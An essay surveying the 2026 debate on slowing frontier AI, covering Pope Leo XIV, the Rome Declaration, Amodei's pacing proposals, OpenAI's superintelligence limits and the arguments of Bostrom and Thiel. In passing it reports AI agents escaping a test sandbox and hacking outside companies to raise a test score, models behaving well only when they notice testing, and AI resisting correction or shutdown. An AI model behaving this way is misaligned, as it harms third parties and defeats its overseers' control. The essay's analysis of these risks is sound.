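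Leo came closer on 30 October, when he told AI researchers at the Vatican that a reliable system in the service of people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, had organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

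A laboratory that took this as its rule would not build a more powerful model until it could control the result, so its progress would slow while control remained difficult. But Leo was comparing the value of two kinds of system, and he did not tell laboratories to stop.

In the same address, he said people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" AI's applications, as quoted in The News International's *Pope Leo warns AI’s future hinges on human choices*. Rejecting an application is different from slowing it down. A town can permanently refuse to let its police scan crowds for wanted faces, however much the software improves, and still adopt a translation program the same week.

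Leo insisted that people must never delegate certain decisions to AI. According to EFE's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026), he wanted decisions that affect human life, freedom and the use of force to remain under effective human oversight. A judge could apply this by refusing to let a program decide who goes to prison, however well it performed in tests. This would rule out one use but would not stop a company from improving the underlying model.

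Leo thought people already knew the ethical principles but lacked international institutions able to put them into practice, and he called this lack the "most urgent" challenge. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people could challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. Such institutions might slow AI, but they might also approve a system quickly after checking it.

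### The Rome Declaration

Three months before that address, the Vatican hosted a gathering whose participants did ask for slower development. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War met on 14 and 15 July 2026 at Borgo Laudato si', in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo near Rome, according to the CADE Project's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI*. It ended on 16 July with the signing of the Rome Declaration at Rome's city hall.

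The signatories of the Rome Declaration included Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and former heads of state and government, according to *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* (Castellano Lubov, 2026). *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026) reports that more than 30 laureates attended the closing ceremony. The total number of signatories is less clear. The CADE Project counts more than 200 participants in the assembly, while Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* says more than 200 people signed.

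The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls on governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared mechanisms, such as verification and evaluations by people inside and outside the companies. In the three paragraphs, Leo does not directly make this request to slow the growth of capability.

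A coordinated slowdown would spare companies the risk of slowing down alone, and verification would let each company check that the others had slowed down. The signatories ask others to "enable" a slowdown but do not say when it should begin, how large it should be or what would end it. Leo, in paragraph 107, also wants people to be able to slow AI development and leaves open how much they should slow it.

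The declaration is more specific about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. It states that no organisation should start, and no government should permit, a fully automated version of this process without the means to monitor the systems and halt them if necessary, so a laboratory with those means could go ahead.

This condition could still limit speed. Suppose an automated laboratory produces a new generation of AI every two weeks, and its staff need six weeks to examine one properly. By the time they finish the first generation, three more exist, each designed by a system that nobody had fully examined. The staff would have to slow the process to one generation every six weeks or find a faster way to examine the systems. The declaration does not say who should decide whether a laboratory's monitoring is good enough,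 and a company eager to continue would be a poor judge.

The signatories support AI that accelerates scientific and medical progress, and do not want everything to slow down. They ask for ways to share AI's benefits. They also want developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be legally liable if the models do not follow them. Their rule against delegating lethal decisions covers only nuclear weapons, which they say no automated system should ever decide to launch. News reports connected the declaration with autonomous weapons, but it contains no call for a ban on them.

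Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), a record kept at Baylor University, notes that the gathering was explicitly presented as a way of putting *Magnifica Humanitas* into practice. Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, also linked the declaration to Leo's "way of Nehemiah", which he took to mean that people can deal with AI only together. At least one senior Vatican official therefore welcomed the declaration, but that does not make it Church teaching. A Catholic who rejects a slowdown of frontier AI disagrees with the signatories but not necessarily with the pope.

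### Catholic advisers and evangelicals

Some Catholics who work on AI have been more direct than Leo. When several AI company leaders asked for slower development in September 2026, two Catholic specialists supported them (Christian 2026, *Experts*). Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes a chatbot trained on Church teaching, called the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University and member of a Vatican working group, argued that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgement.

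Green's argument depends on what insiders happen to think, so it would support rapid development if most of them came to favour it. It is also in tension with Leo's complaint that a few companies decide for everyone, because the insiders work for those companies. Their warnings are good evidence about the risks, but not about who should decide how fast AI develops.

In October 2025, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, signed an appeal to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. He signed as an individual.

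Some American evangelicals want to stop superintelligence but do not want other AI to slow down. In May 2025 the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump that the country should rapidly develop AI tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but should not build autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Leo makes almost the opposite request in paragraph 106, where he asks for slower adoption at times and does not mention stopping a particular line of research. A Christian could consistently accept both requests.

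### Ethical guidance that sets no pace

Most joint religious statements on AI do not ask for it to slow down. For example, the statement that Christian and Jewish leaders issued in Rome in October 2025 asks for ethical boundaries on developing and using AI, which a developer could accept while still working as fast as possible within them. The statement's signatories included Kristine Torjesen, president of BioLogos, an American faith and science organisation, according to Christian Daily.

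The best-known interfaith text is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in January 2023, and leaders of Eastern religions, including Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith, signed in Hiroshima in July 2024, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*. The Hiroshima event included eleven world religions and added sixteen signatories, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024).

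The Rome Call has six principles, none of which concerns speed: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. A strict reading of "reliability" could delay a release, because testing a model in dozens of languages and for many kinds of user takes time. But each company decides how much testing is enough, so it can sign the Call without changing its release schedule.

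The signatures from Hiroshima are therefore evidence that leaders from many religions want ethical AI, but not that they want slower AI. Soka Gakkai International and the World Council of Churches do ask people to stop some uses of AI in war, but their demands would let companies keep improving the same models for other customers.

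## The case for slowing AI made by researchers and AI companies

Pope Leo asks people to sometimes adopt AI more slowly. Several heads of AI companies now go further and want AI's capability to grow more slowly. The best-known appeal is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published on 12 September 2026. His main reason is the danger of losing control of AI.

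### Irreversible harm, weak control and missing consent

Researchers and executives have each made parts of the moral argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI could cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to understand and control it.
3. The people who would suffer the harm have not agreed to the risk.
4. So the builders should slow down until their safeguards catch up.

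The first step in the argument combines a forecast with a moral judgement. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could eventually repair that damage, but not a world in which AI systems could stop anyone from correcting them or switching them off. The moral judgement is that builders should take special care to avoid irreversible losses. Small risks of this kind also add up. If each new generation of AI carried a 1 per cent chance of permanent loss of control, the chance over 50 generations would be about 40 per cent.

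The second step in the argument is the claim that AI models are getting harder to evaluate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of checking a model's aims to get worse, partly because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. He thinks AI will also help with safety research, but probably not fast enough.

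However, Anthropic's larger recent models scored better than its smaller ones on automated tests for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. Lower scores are better, and they fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only then, so these scores cannot show that control is keeping up.

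The third step concerns who may impose a risk on others. A person who fears flying can take the train, but nobody can opt out of a world that contains superintelligence. Since billions of people can't each consent individually, this step has to mean that the public should decide through its institutions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, accept part of this. They hold that society must decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Critics can reply that patients waiting for a cure have not consented to a delay either.

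The conclusion also assumes that laboratories would use the extra time for safety research, since otherwise a delay would only postpone the danger.

### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The laboratories carried on, and their systems are now far more powerful than the original GPT-4, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes.

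Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people well or act coherently on their own. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about rules, because the independent evaluators he now wants inside AI companies could have started work on GPT-4 and would have three years' practice by now.

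OpenAI's leaders also opposed stopping the development of superintelligence. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and might take something like a global surveillance regime.

The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, had a narrower target and no time limit. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom SiliconANGLE (2025) describes as two of the most prominent figures in AI research, and religious figures such as the Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti.

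The two conditions address the second and third steps of the argument. If every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public did not want it, the ban would stay. A religious signatory might value the second condition, public buy-in, most because it gives people other than engineers a say in the future of humanity. The statement does not name anyone to enforce the ban or to judge when scientists agree broadly enough. SiliconANGLE also reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64 per cent wanted work on superhuman AI either suspended until it is proven safe or banned outright. This suggests public buy-in was missing in 2025, at least in the United States.

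### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

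A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the following day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and close to 1,400 by 23 September, when Christian counted Amodei among the signatories. The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

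The letter asks for tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. Someone who expects never to need a slowdown could still sign, so the signature count does not show that 1,400 insiders want AI to slow down now. Some of them have doubts about slowing it at all. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, would rather the laboratories design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. OpenAI backed the letter as a company, in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

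Pachocki was more direct on 6 September. He wrote that alignment and monitoring were still too weak for companies to keep building larger models "at maximum speed for much longer", and he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards, according to Mink in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

Amodei's essay followed six days later. His first reason for slowing down is recursive self-improvement. Since about the summer of 2026, he writes, AI has advanced drastically faster, mainly because it helps build the next generation of AI. His second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective". The attack did little damage, but he argues that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He also reports milder incidents at other companies, including his own.

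Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so outsiders could check whether a promised slowdown was real. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

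Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed the plan. But Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would slow the release of new capabilities but not their development, and it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a company's own test.

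In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei turned his plan into an outline for an American law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, every leading laboratory would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security work.

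The length of the wait matters a great deal if AI learns to build its own successors. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait.

### Limits on superintelligence and how to measure them

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They now say they would give up superintelligence altogether if creating it meant people lost control of their future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In 2023 they had described superintelligence as almost impossible to stop.

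Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want two rules, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The first would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with one that depends on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. The second would set evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so good safeguards alone would not end the slowdown. The limits could rise as confidence in safety and human abilities grew, and society would have to choose how far.

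They propose setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model reads a text it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next piece, or "token". Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. Lower numbers mean better predictions. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the right token, and a loss of 0.8 to 45 per cent.

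In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki matches these numbers to what the company's models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step at about 0.91, and models acquired transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which number. This unpredictability makes a limit more attractive, since a limit would stop laboratories before an unknown danger appeared, but it also means nobody can say which number is safe.

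Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks. One is that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which developers reward the model for solving problems. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149 on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137. A limit barring losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

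Kaplan's second objection is that a company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). His third is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents, so a badly designed limit could make AI more dangerous.

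Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already called for "other measurements" and conceded that losses are hard to compare between laboratories, so the two disagree more about how much weight to give perplexity than about whether to set limits. Outsiders do not yet have a common scale for checking either company's position. InfoCom reports that OpenAI calculated its figures from internal code, which nobody else can use to verify them.

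| Proposal | What would slow | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | The laboratories, or governments if they refused | At least six months passing |
| Statement on Superintelligence | The building of superintelligence, which would stop | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet, but it would prepare ways to slow automated AI development | An international effort would have to decide | Not specified |
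| Amodei, September | Growth in frontier capability | Companies and governments, with evaluators checking | For each model, outside confirmation that its safeguards are adequate |
| Amodei, November | The use of each new model to build the next | American law | 60 to 90 days passing |
| Altman and Brockman | Growth past agreed thresholds | Left open | Proof of adequate safeguards, and society's consent to smarter AI |
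| Kaplan | The same growth, measured in more ways | Not settled, though resident auditors would help | Not specified |

### Catastrophe, power and human dignity

Leo and the company leaders agree that rules lag behind the technology and that competition makes people careless. Leo asks for AI to be free of commercial and geopolitical rivalry, the same pressure Altman and Brockman describe when they complain that pausing alone is a competitive disadvantage. The third step of the argument, about consent, resembles Leo's objection that a few companies decide for everyone.

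They differ over what would count as success. If one company learned to control superintelligence perfectly and then used it to run most of the world's businesses, the four-step argument would give it no reason to slow down further, because the safeguards would have caught up. Leo would still object to so much power in so few hands. If every country instead shared control of a single laboratory, that would answer much of his complaint about power. But if the laboratory was about to build a system nobody could switch off, the danger Amodei describes would remain.

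Altman names two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong, loss of control and the concentration of power, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He thinks it could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. Whether a slowdown spreads power depends on its design. Companies that are behind could catch up if all had to stop at the same threshold, but the leaders would probably keep their lead if all had to wait 90 days between models.

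A larger difference between Amodei and Leo concerns human dignity. A firm could use a safe and fully controllable system to dismiss its older clerks or to keep lonely children talking to a machine. People like these clerks are central to Leo's reasons for slowing down. Amodei lists economic disruption among AI's risks, but neither of his two reasons for slowing down concerns such people. The American bishops' new task force on AI is mainly concerned with individuals, families and the most vulnerable, according to Angelus News. In September, more than a dozen bishops went to Congress to ask for safety guardrails and laws to protect children online.

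The two cases therefore lead to different kinds of slowdown. A laboratory can follow Amodei's advice by holding back its next model, but a hospital can still buy last year's model without the rigorous evaluation that Leo asks for.

### Companies that call for a slowdown and keep racing

OpenAI launched a new flagship model days before Pachocki's September essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, as Tech Trenches points out. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that raised the same question about both companies.

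OpenAI and Anthropic can point to some sacrifices of their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, without knowing whether its rivals would do the same. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and the products that bring in current revenue arrived on schedule. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

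The executives mainly answer that a company cannot solve the problem alone. Axios describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer that both slow down, but each gains by racing, whatever the other does. An executive can therefore sincerely want a common limit and keep racing until there is one. An executive who wanted only good publicity would behave the same way, so outsiders have to look at what each company does to bring about a binding limit. Amodei has asked for a law because he does not think voluntary measures can ensure that everyone complies. He also opposes shielding companies from lawsuits or stopping American states from passing stricter rules.

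His other answer is that Anthropic can start a "race to the top". In his second essay he says this means adopting a good practice so visibly that competitors copy it, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then often take an interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

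Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which leads others to race too. He also argues that its safety standards would be inadequate even if everyone copied them. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in time.

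AI companies can be right about the need to slow down even if they are racing, but the charge that they are racing is a good reason not to let them judge for themselves whether their safeguards have caught up. The remedy they offer is incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators the same access as employees, but according to Mowshowitz, neither has fully provided it, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

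## The case against slowing AI

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI hold that no company can safely slow down alone, because a rival would overtake it. Some opponents of slowing AI apply the same reasoning to countries. Others object that delay would lead to more deaths, give governments too much power, or hold back work that God wants people to do.

### Handing the lead to a rival

The American investor Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which supplies the Maven targeting system. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado on 30 June 2026, he argued that American policymakers might heed *Magnifica Humanitas* but that China's leaders probably would not. He said the encyclical therefore threatened to slow only one side of the race and that Pope Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", according to the National Catholic Reporter. The audience laughed. Hale (2026) reports in *A Useful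 Idiot for the Chinese Communists* that Thiel attacked the pope again in Berlin in September.

The church historian Massimo Faggioli sees in Thiel's remarks a Cold War mentality that treats anyone not working with us as working for the enemy. That may describe Thiel's outlook fairly, but it does not answer his prediction about China. A better reply is that Leo mainly asked for slower adoption, which would not stop American laboratories from training their next models. Thiel's argument is stronger against the Rome Declaration and Amodei's essays, which call for slower growth in capability itself.

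How long a country can slow AI development without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. A country that is six months ahead can spend three of them on safety tests and still be in front. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "burning" a lead. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he finds it relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A longer slowdown would need an agreement that each side could check.

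Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would be much easier than enforcing a permanent limit on the speed of development. To enforce a limit, inspectors would need access to a data centre's records or chips, because training a new model may look from outside like answering customers' questions. They could not see a researcher inventing a better algorithm. Bostrom also warns that some signatories might cheat in secret, and that accusations of cheating could start a conflict.

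China's public statements give some support to each side. In November 2023 it joined the United States and other governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But since 2017 China has also aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its statements show that it is willing to negotiate about AI, but none of them commits it to slowing down or admitting inspectors.

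### The lives that a delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. Bostrom argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths, so a world without it is not safe either. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation, and he rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

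His simplest calculation compares life expectancies. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, people could expect about 1,400 more years. Suppose that launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching still raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

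That compares launching now with never launching, but the dispute over slowing AI is mostly about shorter delays. In an invented example, eight billion people are alive, and launching superintelligence today has a 10 per cent chance of killing them all. If the launch goes well, nobody dies of anything afterwards. During a year's delay, 62 million people die whom a successful launch would have saved, but researchers make the launch safer.

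At a 10 per cent risk, launching today would kill an expected 800 million people. Waiting a year would save lives overall if it reduced the risk to below 9.3 per cent. If the risk fell to 5 per cent, the delay would save about 340 million people in expectation, but if it fell only to 9.5 per cent, there would be about 16 million more deaths than if the launch went ahead today.

The required fall in risk changes greatly with the assumptions:

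| Who counts, and what AI would prevent | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| People alive today, and AI would prevent every death that year | 0.7 percentage points |
| People alive today, and AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths | 0.07 points |
| People alive today and 792 billion future people, and AI would prevent every death that year | 0.007 points |
| The same 800 billion, if AI would also remove a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.1 points |

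If future generations count, extinction is a hundred times worse in this example, while the harm from a year's deaths stays the same. A very small gain in safety then justifies waiting. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

But someone who counts future people must also count every other way humanity could die out. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce dangers such as engineered diseases. Delay therefore tends to help if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others combined, and to hurt if it is small. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that people who cared only about their own survival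 should accept an even higher risk.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. His formula for the best waiting time, in years, is

T = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk if people launch superintelligence now, and r is the rate at which research reduces that risk. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 1/40 before superintelligence (m₀) and 1/1,400 afterwards (m₁). If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best choice by this formula is to launch immediately if research removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best wait is about nine years if research removes 10 per cent a year, and four years if it removes half.

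Bostrom's formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent, but 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.8 per cent of eight billion people a year. Most people are young enough to survive a wait of a year or two. If a year of research cut a 10 per cent risk to 9 per cent, launching now would be better under the formula, but at the actual death rate the lower risk would save more lives than the delay would lose. The error would be smaller for a delay of several decades, since today's young people would grow old.

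Bostrom would build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The pause would last about as long as the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. The main difference is that Amodei fears AI that builds its successors inside a laboratory, and a pause before deployment could come too late for that. AI can also escape before deployment, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during a test.

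In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic complained that it assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems" and that people would still quote it to argue for speed. Bostrom replied that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of ethics, but a part worth studying by itself.

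One of those moral problems is who is entitled to accept the risk. A heart patient consents to her own operation, but superintelligence would put everyone at risk, whether or not they consented. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so he thinks giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. This is a difficulty for Leo, who urges caution partly out of concern for those left behind. Leo could answer that the poor would benefit only if somebody made sure the treatments reached them.

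### The power to stop a technology

Rules that slow AI can protect the companies that are already ahead. If every new model needed a $50 million audit, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of its revenue on each one, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Governments could reduce this problem by auditing only the most capable models, but a new company that caught up would still have to pay.

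Bostrom also lists several ways a pause could give governments dangerous power. A ban with an exception for national security would move AI from civilian companies into armed forces, with less public oversight. A worldwide ban would need a strong enforcement apparatus, which might drift towards totalitarianism. A temporary halt might become permanent, because each new group of officials would find its own reasons to wait.

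Thiel has turned this worry into a religious argument. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition gains power over the world before Christ returns. He repeated the series near the Vatican in March 2026, and the Catholic universities initially associated with it denied any official involvement, according to *Peter Thiel brings his lectures on the Antichrist to the Vatican's doorstep* (Winfield, 2026).

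His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The Bible warns that people will be talking of "peace and safety" just before destruction comes.
2. People today are terrified that nuclear war, climate change or AI will destroy them.
3. Their fear makes them willing to give up freedom to a world authority that promises safety by restraining technology.
4. Such an authority would be totalitarian, and the Antichrist could rule through it.
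5. So people who campaign to halt technology are preparing his way, whatever they intend.

Thiel told his audience that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in earlier centuries, but today is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that he gave as examples the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI. According to The Week's *Religion*, Thiel called such critics "legionnaires of the Antichrist". WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a sympathetic account from an evangelical magazine, says he thinks people fear Armageddon too much and the Antichrist too little.

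In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay on Pope Benedict XVI in the religious journal *First Things*. *Il Foglio* printed an abridged version in *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026). Thiel and Wolfe think Benedict believed he was living at the end of time. They compare the Antichrist with Hans Küng, a Swiss theologian who hoped that a shared ethic among the world's religions would bring peace between nations. By the same reasoning, they would have to be suspicious of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which leaders of many religions have signed.

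Several theologians have answered Thiel. The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, quoted in The Advocate, objects that this view treats any attempt to regulate or slow AI as preparation for the Antichrist's reign. No rule could then be good, whatever it required. The Franciscan Paolo Benanti accuses Thiel of believing that society cannot govern itself and that an elite must impose order. If Benanti is right, Thiel objects less to concentrated power than to who would hold it.

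Another objection to Thiel draws on the work of his own teacher, René Girard of Stanford, who argued that communities keep the peace by uniting against a scapegoat, and that Christianity reveals the victim's innocence. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* criticizes Thiel for holding up a 22-year-old Swede as the sum of all evil. Word on Fire adds that attempts to identify the Antichrist have a long and notorious history.

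Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. Self-interest does not make an argument false, and Lichtenberg considers the theology serious. But the same theology can also support Thiel's opponents. The Catechism describes the Antichrist's deception as one by which "man glorifies himself in place of God". A company that promised to abolish death through superintelligence would fit that description at least as well as an official who inspected its data centres.

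Even without its claims about the Antichrist, Thiel's argument contains a reasonable warning about any authority that could stop technology everywhere. The warning applies best to a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence, which would need close surveillance for as long as it lasted. The argument is weak against more limited measures. International inspectors have checked civilian nuclear sites in most countries for decades without creating a world government, and an American law requiring AI laboratories to wait 90 days between models would be even less likely to create one.

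### Healing and creating as religious duties

Some Christians have religious reasons to want technology to advance. In a 2015 essay, Thiel argued that the Judeo-Western tradition expects people to master chaos and nature. The Public Intellectuals Project's *Godly Capitalism and The Movement to Order* quotes him as saying that this movement "begins in Genesis". The pastors who wrote to President Trump in 2025 also wanted AI to cure diseases quickly.

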